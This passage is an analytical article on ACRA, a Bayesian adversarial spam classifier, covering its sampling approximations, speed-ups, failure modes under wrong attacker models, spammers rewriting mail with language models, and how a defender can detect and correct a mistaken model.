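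The mistake can change the decision. In the two-word example, the single terms have a standard deviation of 0.072. The user who scores false alarms at −5 has a threshold of 0.45, and the full sum of 0.584 is above it. But 0.584 − 2 × 0.072 is 0.440, which is below the threshold, so if she checks the printed rule once, at the end of a large sample, she will deliver the message. With the correct deviation, 25 draws give a lower limit of about 0.555, so she flags the message.

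Naveiro Flores prints the same formula in his thesis. In both works, the step that updates the estimate after each draw also leaves out the factor Q. Without Q, this step gives a variance of −0.18 after two draws of the "prize" message, so the experiments can't have used the formulas exactly as printed. The formulas need Q restored and the deviation divided by √N.

The filter also probably doesn't need a margin. The threshold t already reflects how much worse the user considers a false alarm than a missed spam message. Requiring two further deviations penalises false alarms a second time, by an amount unrelated to her preferences. The deviation would be more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. The filter could stop once the estimate is either clearly above or clearly below t, and if the draws run out first, choose whichever label the estimate favours.

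The filter can deliver a message without simulation if Q is below t, because no attack probability exceeds 1 and so the sum can't exceed Q. In the two-word example, with both errors equally bad, this clears every message without "prize", including 80% of legitimate mail.

### What smaller samples do to accuracy

Naveiro and colleagues tested sampling on Spambase with one added word. They simulated 1,000 spammers for each original and treated both kinds of error as equally bad. A sample size of 0.50 means half as many draws as there are candidate originals.

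| Sample size | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 | 91.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| 0.50 | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% |
| 0.25 | 88.5% | 2.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.10 | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% |

Halving the computation only increases the number of spam emails the filter misses in a typical test set from about 80 to about 90. At a sample size of 0.25, it misses about 118, and its accuracy is about the same as that of naive Bayes on clean mail. At 0.10, it misses about 168. Even the smallest sample beats naive Bayes under attack on all three measures, but its false negative rate varies by 12 points between splits of the data, compared with 2.2 for the full sum.

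As the sample shrinks, the filter misses more spam but raises fewer false alarms, because it flags a message only if the message clears the margin and delivers it otherwise. With fewer draws, a spam message has fewer chances to clear the margin, and a legitimate message has fewer chances to clear it by luck.

The formula for the deviation also divides by zero when the sample is a single draw. If the spammer can add one word, a message with 12 listed words has only 13 candidate originals, so a sample size of 0.10 amounts to one draw. The paper doesn't explain what the program does in such cases, but if it delivers the message, that would account for much of the missed spam in the last row.

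At 0.75, the rule with a safety margin has a false positive rate of 3.2%, against 1.9% for the full sum, which is odd because the margin should reduce false alarms. The likely reason is the repeated checking. Suppose half the draws for a legitimate message have an attack probability of 0.6 and half have 0.1, and the filter should flag the message only if the average exceeds 0.4. The true average is 0.35, so the message should go through. But one time in four, the first two draws both give 0.6. The estimated deviation is then zero or close to it, and the filter flags the message immediately. Longer samples give this error more chances to occur, which fits the fall in false alarms from 3.2% to 1.6% as the samples shrink. Requiring a minimum number of draws before the first check would prevent most of these errors.

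### How much time does it save?

The authors divided the running time of full ACRA by that of the sampled version.

| Sample size | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.86 | 1.31 |
| 0.50 | 5.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 6.20 | 3.69 |

The median speedups are about what the smaller sample size alone would give, since half the draws should take half the time. The mean speedups are higher because some messages clear the margin after a few draws, and the program finishes those much sooner.

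The mean speedup of 5.3 times overstates how much faster a mail server would process its mail. Only flagged messages can stop early, and at a sample size of 0.50 the filter flags about a third of the test mail. The other two-thirds use every draw. If all messages took equally long under full ACRA and the flagged ones now took no time, the server would still need a third of its original time, so it would process its mail at most three times as fast. A rule that could also stop early to deliver a message would help more, because the filter delivers most of the mail.

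The calculation is also easy to split between processors, since the terms for different originals don't depend on one another. On a 16-core processor, with a sample size of 0.50 and no early stopping, the mean speed-up was 4.86 and the median 4.53. The paper describes this as a huge improvement, but it is well short of 16. It is also unclear whether the baseline was the full sum or the half-size sample on one core. If it was the full sum, sampling accounts for a factor of two and the extra cores for only about 2.4.

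The shortfall may come from how the work was divided among the cores. For a message with 13 candidate originals, a half-size sample has six or seven terms, so at least nine of the 16 cores are idle. The paper also suggests dividing the 1,000 simulated spammers among the cores, which would keep all of them busy. A server with a queue of mail could more simply give each core a different message. Each message would take as long as it does on one core, but the server could classify nearly 16 times as many.

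### Doing the work in advance

Simulating fewer attackers per original would also save time, but the correction for zero counts would then distort the attack probabilities more.

Naveiro and colleagues also propose using a regression to predict attack probabilities. The defender simulates attackers in detail for a selection of originals and outcomes, then fits the regression to predict the attack probability for other pairs of original and observed instances. For the email with 20 words, the filter would make 211 quick predictions instead of solving 211,000 attackers' problems. The paper doesn't test the regression. Attack probabilities can change abruptly when two options are almost equally good for the spammer, so a smooth regression might be least accurate in those cases. The defender would also have to repeat the simulations whenever she changed her assumptions about the spammer.

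The filter could save some of the work, without any approximation, by storing the simulation results for each candidate original and reusing them for later emails with the same candidate. This works because what a simulated spammer does with an original doesn't depend on which email later arrives, so 1,000 simulations of one original give the probabilities of all its possible outcomes. Reuse would suit spam campaigns, in which many messages differ by only a word or two.

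For images, even these reductions aren't enough, because there are too many candidate originals to list and simulated images would almost never match the observed one. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* therefore uses the attacker model during training instead, to produce altered versions of the training images for the classifier to learn from. The defender runs these simulations once, before the classifier goes into use. When an image arrives, the classifier computes the class probabilities directly from its features, without inferring what the image looked like before the attack or averaging over possible originals.

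## When does the protection fail?

ACRA can misclassify messages even with unlimited computing power, because its probabilities depend on assumptions about spammers and mail. Some of these assumptions do little harm when wrong, but others can make the filter worse than naive Bayes.

### When nobody attacks

In the two-word example, if both kinds of error are equally bad, ACRA and naive Bayes disagree only about messages that contain both "prize" and "seminar". ACRA flags all of these messages, so its errors are the legitimate ones, which make up 6% of all mail whether or not spammers attack. Naive Bayes delivers them all, so its errors are the spam, which makes up 3.2% of all mail if nobody attacks and 23.4% if the true attack probability is 0.7. ACRA therefore does worse than naive Bayes when the true attack probability is below about 0.097.

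Per 1,000 messages, the defence adds 28 errors when no spammers attack and prevents 174 when seven in ten do. If spammers alternate between these two behaviours, the defence reduces total errors as long as the second occurs more than about 14% of the time.

When nobody attacks, the defence lowers the score more for a user who strongly dislikes false alarms. If she scores each false alarm at −5, ACRA's verdicts also differ from those of naive Bayes on messages with only "prize". Per 1,000 messages, the defence lowers her total score by 512 points when nobody attacks and raises it by 294 when seven in ten spammers do. Spammers would have to attack about 63% of the time for her to break even.

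She can avoid much of this loss by including quiet periods in her model. If she thinks an attack is as likely as a quiet period, her model uses an attack probability of 0.35 instead of 0.7, and her filter gives the same verdicts as naive Bayes.

Overestimating the attack probability is much more harmful. If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as delivering spam, any assumed attack probability between 0.097 and 0.79 leads to the same verdicts. Above 0.79, the filter also delivers messages with only "prize", and the extra errors when there is no attack rise from 28 to 256 per 1,000 messages. The filter that Naveiro and colleagues tested on Spambase may share this weakness, because it gives very little weight to unaltered spam.

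### Training data that already contain the attack

ACRA learns what unaltered spam looks like and then adds the effect of the attack. If the training data already include altered spam, ACRA counts the attack twice.

ACRA can increase errors when the training data already includes altered messages. Suppose seven in ten spammers add "seminar" and the defender retrains naive Bayes on their mail. That filter makes 200 errors per 1,000 messages, as many as ACRA trained on clean data. If she then adds ACRA, still with an attack probability of 0.7, the spam probability of a message with only "prize" drops to 39%, when the correct figure is 59%. The filter therefore delivers these messages and makes 226 errors, 26 more than without ACRA.

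In practice, the training data could easily contain messages that attackers have already altered. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes modern spam filters as learning continuously from incoming messages, which include those that spammers have disguised. The defender could train on an archive from before the attacks began, but ordinary mail and spam both change over time, so the archive gradually becomes unrepresentative of both.

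An attacker may also corrupt the training data. Rios Insua and colleagues give a general rule for this case, in which the defender averages over possible original training sets as well as possible original messages. Their worked classification example covers only altered messages. The full rule would be hard to apply. For example, Spambase provides about 3,450 training emails, and if the attacker may have changed the labels of up to two of them, there are about six million possible original training sets. The defender would have to train a classifier on each one or find a shortcut.

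### Attacks outside the list

As with metame, an attack missing from the defender's list can leave the true original out of her sum.

In the two-word example, the list contains a single attack, adding "seminar". Suppose 30% of spammers whose messages have only "prize" replace that word with "reward" and add "seminar". Of the two words, their messages now contain only "seminar", so the filter gives them a spam probability of 3.2% instead of the correct 28%.

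Adding the new attack to the list would correct the probability, but the filter would still deliver the messages if blocking a legitimate message is as bad as delivering spam. The spam probability would exceed 50% only if more than 81% of these spammers made the change, because so many legitimate messages contain "seminar" without "prize". To catch this spam, the defender needs a new feature, such as the word "reward".

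Rios Insua and colleagues raise a similar problem with images. Researchers often assume that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, which keeps the alteration invisible to people. A defence built on this assumption may be useless against an attacker who prints a sticker that fools the classifier and puts it in front of the camera, because the sticker conspicuously changes one part of the image.

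### Messages that a language model rewrites

A spammer can ask a language model to rewrite a whole message, which may add and remove many listed words at once. With Spambase's 54 words, any of the 2⁵⁴ possible emails could be the original. The model can also produce different text for the same request, so the attack is no longer deterministic.

Suppose the language model keeps the spammer's offer but chooses the listed words without regard to how he first phrased it. Let g(x') be the probability that its output has the features x'. Every original then has the same attack probability, g(x'), and ACRA's sum becomes

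Σ g(x') · P(x | malicious) = g(x') · Σ P(x | malicious) = g(x')

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible originals add up to 1. The defender now can't learn anything about the original wording from the observed words, so trying to infer it doesn't help. She only needs g(x'), which she can estimate by having a language model rewrite known spam and counting the results. If only a share λ of spammers rewrite their messages this way and the others change nothing, the sum is (1 − λ) · P(x' | malicious) + λ · g(x').

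Even a perfect estimate of g(x') helps only if the rewritten spam still differs from legitimate mail. If every spammer in the two-word example used a language model that produced the same mix of the two words as legitimate mail, every message would have a 40% probability of being spam. The best filter for a user who considers both errors equally bad would then deliver every message, including the spam.

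Recent studies, mostly of phishing, suggest that rewriting does move malicious mail in this direction. Phishing emails trick readers into, for example, revealing a password or opening a harmful file. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that phishing emails from commercial language models are more similar in meaning to legitimate mail than older phishing emails are. But similarity scores don't measure how many of these emails would get past a given filter.

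*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tested the effect on classification more directly. The researchers used a language model to write six new versions of each of 3,300 real emails, with the same purpose but different lengths and organisations. Two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, then sorted all 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Qwen was less accurate on the new versions than on the originals, while Gemini was up to two percentage points more accurate.

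Both models were often inconsistent across versions of the same email, which those averages don't show. When Qwen saw only the subject and body, it classified all seven versions correctly for 53% of the original emails and all seven wrongly for 15%. It got some versions right and others wrong for the remaining 32%, compared with 25% for Gemini. Nobody had written these versions to evade a filter, so a spammer who tried several and kept the most successful might get past it considerably more often.

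Toth and colleagues also cite two studies of older kinds of filter. Pajola and colleagues found that standard classifiers trained on old email collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on emails written by a language model. The legitimate emails in that test were synthetic too, so some of the loss may have come from unfamiliar legitimate mail. Afane and colleagues found that rephrasing phishing emails made them harder for Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint to detect.

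*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) combines standard classifiers with more thorough text cleaning before classification. It reports an accuracy of 94% and describes its models as resilient to phishing emails from ChatGPT and Llama. Cleaning can undo a misspelling or stray punctuation, but it can't recover the original wording of a message that a language model has rewritten.

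None of these studies tested ACRA, but they suggest that a defender should rely less on wording and more on features that rewriting doesn't change. When Toth and colleagues added the sender, links and attachment names, Qwen accepted 882 phishing emails as valid instead of 1,190, and Gemini accepted 13 instead of 33. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because their rewritten phishing emails always used lookalike or invented web domains, while a real attacker may have taken over a genuine account. The added details also led both models to accept more ordinary spam as valid.

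### Feature changes and working files

A spammer can usually make a given change to an email's features, since he can always add a word. Changing a program's features is harder because the change may break the program. The malware detector of Gallego and colleagues records whether a file contains particular instructions, registers, system calls and imported functions. They simulated attacks by switching these features on or off, without producing the altered files.

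Some of those switches would break the program. Malware that encrypts a victim's files has to write to the disk, so its author can't delete the call for writing without finding a replacement, which might change several other features. Adding an instruction that has no effect is much easier. A realistic list would therefore treat additions and deletions differently, and would depend on what each program needs to run.

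Features also change together. A new system call may require a new entry in the file's list of imports, so a single edit to the program can alter two features. A malware writer could easily make that edit, but a simulated attacker limited to changing one feature can't. The simulation also includes some impossible attacks, such as adding a system call without the import it requires.

Both errors affect the defence. If 60% of simulated attackers choose a change that would break the file, the changes that real attackers can make share only the remaining 40% of the probability, and the classifier may give the true original too little weight. The test results are also hard to interpret. The drop in the undefended detector's accuracy shows how sensitive it is to one feature, but real malware writers might do less damage because they can't make some of the changes, or more because they can make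 many changes at once.

The defender can avoid these problems by measuring how real changes to programs affect their features, as Redondo and Ríos Insua did with metame, and by checking that the altered files still work.

### When legitimate senders adapt

ACRA assumes that only malicious items change, but a filter also gives some legitimate senders a reason to change their mail. In the two-word example, naive Bayes flags every legitimate message with only "prize". A charity that runs a raffle might notice that its newsletters are being filtered out and start mentioning its seminars in them.

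To allow for this, Naveiro and colleagues replace P(x' | innocent) in ACRA's rule with a second weighted sum:

Σ P(x → x' | innocent) · P(x | innocent), summed over the candidate originals

Suppose half of the legitimate senders whose messages contain "prize" but not "seminar" start adding "seminar". The share of legitimate mail with both words rises from 10% to 15%, and the probability that a message with both words is spam falls from 79.6% to 72.2%. A user who scores false alarms at −5 flags messages whose spam probability is above 75%, so she should now deliver these messages, but the original rule would still flag them.

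The same formula covers a saboteur who alters innocent mail to get it flagged, but Gallego and colleagues leave that case to future work. The defender would need a separate model of the saboteur's aims, because the saboteur gains from false positives, which a spammer doesn't care about.

### Several attackers, including careless ones

The model describes one attacker who always makes the best choice by his own lights. Real mail comes from many spammers, and Naveiro and colleagues say that the method could be adapted to several attackers and to random attacks. With several attackers, the malicious sum becomes

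Σ P(attacker j | malicious) · Σ Pⱼ(x → x') · P(x | malicious, attacker j)

where the outer sum runs over the attackers and the inner one over the candidate originals. The defender can't simply average the spammers' attack probabilities, because they may send different kinds of message.

Suppose two spammers each send half of all spam. One uses "prize" in every message and always adds "seminar". The other uses "prize" in 60% of his messages and never adds anything. Averaging their attack probabilities gives 0.5. But the first spammer writes 62.5% of the spam that originally contains only "prize", so the correct attack probability is 0.625. For a message with both words, the sum is 0.53 with the correct probability and 0.44 with the average. The user who scores false alarms at −5 has a threshold of 0.45, so using the average would change her verdict.

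Careless attackers are easier to include in the model, because the defender can assume that, say, one spammer in ten chooses among his options at random. If a message gives him 43 options, each has a probability of at least 0.1/43, or about 0.2%, even if no rational spammer would choose it. This keeps unlikely originals in the sum without giving them much influence, but it doesn't account for changes missing from the list.

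### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who understands the defence can look for disguises that the defender considers unlikely. He doesn't need to know her exact distributions if he can learn enough from which messages get through. Predicting one more step of his reasoning doesn't rule this out, because he may also think one step further. The defender can make his task harder by allowing for several kinds of attacker, using features that are difficult to change, and limiting how much strangers can test the filter.

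A Bayesian classifier is not necessarily safer against an attacker who alters its input. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked models that average their predictions over many plausible parameter settings. In one test, a winery reports slightly false measurements so that the model values a wine at 3 units instead of about 1.4. An attacker who didn't know the model's structure did almost as well as one who knew everything. At the largest alteration tested, an attacker with only the seven most predictive of the 11 measurements typically missed the target value by 0.43 units, compared with 1.36 for an attacker with the seven least predictive.

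Arce and colleagues also attacked the model's uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits is normally more uncertain when it is given a letter, so a user can set aside images with high uncertainty. Small changes to the images made the network uncertain about digits and more confident about letters, until its uncertainty was nearly useless for telling them apart. They suggest protecting the most influential features and keeping details of the model secret, but call these only partial solutions.

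These experiments did not test ACRA, whose main uncertainty is about the attacker rather than the classifier's parameters. They are still relevant because a defender might rely on a Bayesian filter to signal an unfamiliar attack, and the attacker may be able to suppress that signal. The defender therefore needs evidence from outside the classifier.

### How can a defender notice and correct a wrong model?

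One source of evidence is the overall mix of mail, which she can monitor without knowing which messages are spam. The table shows the expected mix among 1,000 messages in the two-word example. In the last column, 30% of spammers whose messages have only "prize" replace that word and add "seminar", and the others change nothing.

| Words in the message received | Nobody attacks | 70% add "seminar" | 30% replace "prize" and add "seminar" |
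|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" and "seminar" | 92 | 294 | 92 |
| "prize" only | 348 | 146 | 262 |
| "seminar" only | 248 | 248 | 334 |
| neither | 312 | 312 | 312 |

The first row shows how common the expected attack is. Each increase of 0.1 in the attack probability adds about 29 messages with both words, so a count of 150 would suggest a probability of about 0.2. The third row can reveal an attack outside the list, because adding "seminar" to "prize" messages never changes the number of messages with only "seminar". That number would usually stay within about 27 of 248 by chance alone, so 334 would be a clear sign that something else is happening.

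The counts don't show whether an attacker caused the change. If a conference season doubled the share of legitimate mail with both words, the count in the first row would rise by 60, and the defender might wrongly raise her estimate of the attack probability by 0.21. To find out, she has to read and label some messages.

Labels also let the defender update her beliefs about the attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues describe an agent that does the same after each of its opponent's moves. That agent sees each move, but a spam filter receives only the finished message, so the defender first has to establish that it was spam.

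Suppose she gives equal probability to two models, one in which 70% of spammers add "seminar" and one in which nobody does. Spam with "prize" also contains "seminar" 73% of the time under the first model and 10% under the second. Each labelled spam message with both words therefore multiplies the odds of the first model by 7.3, and each one with only "prize" by 0.3. After two messages with only "prize", the probability of the first model falls to 8% and the average attack probability to 6%. A filter that treats both kinds of error as equally bad then stops flagging messages with both words.

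In practice, two messages are far too few for such a change. Spam comes in campaigns, and a thousand copies of one message provide little more evidence about spammers in general than one copy. The defender should count campaigns instead of messages, or give each message less weight.

She should also label a random sample of all mail, including mail that the filter has flagged, rather than rely on reports of missed spam. Many of those reports come from people who find spam in their inboxes. In the two-word example, ACRA flags everything with "prize" if both errors are equally bad, so reports from inboxes would never include the messages she needs to see.

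An attacker can exploit this learning by sending undisguised spam until the defender lowers her estimate of the attack probability, then starting to add "seminar". If both kinds of error are equally bad, the defender can guard against this by keeping her estimate just above 0.097, where the two filters tie, but she will then make extra errors while nobody attacks.
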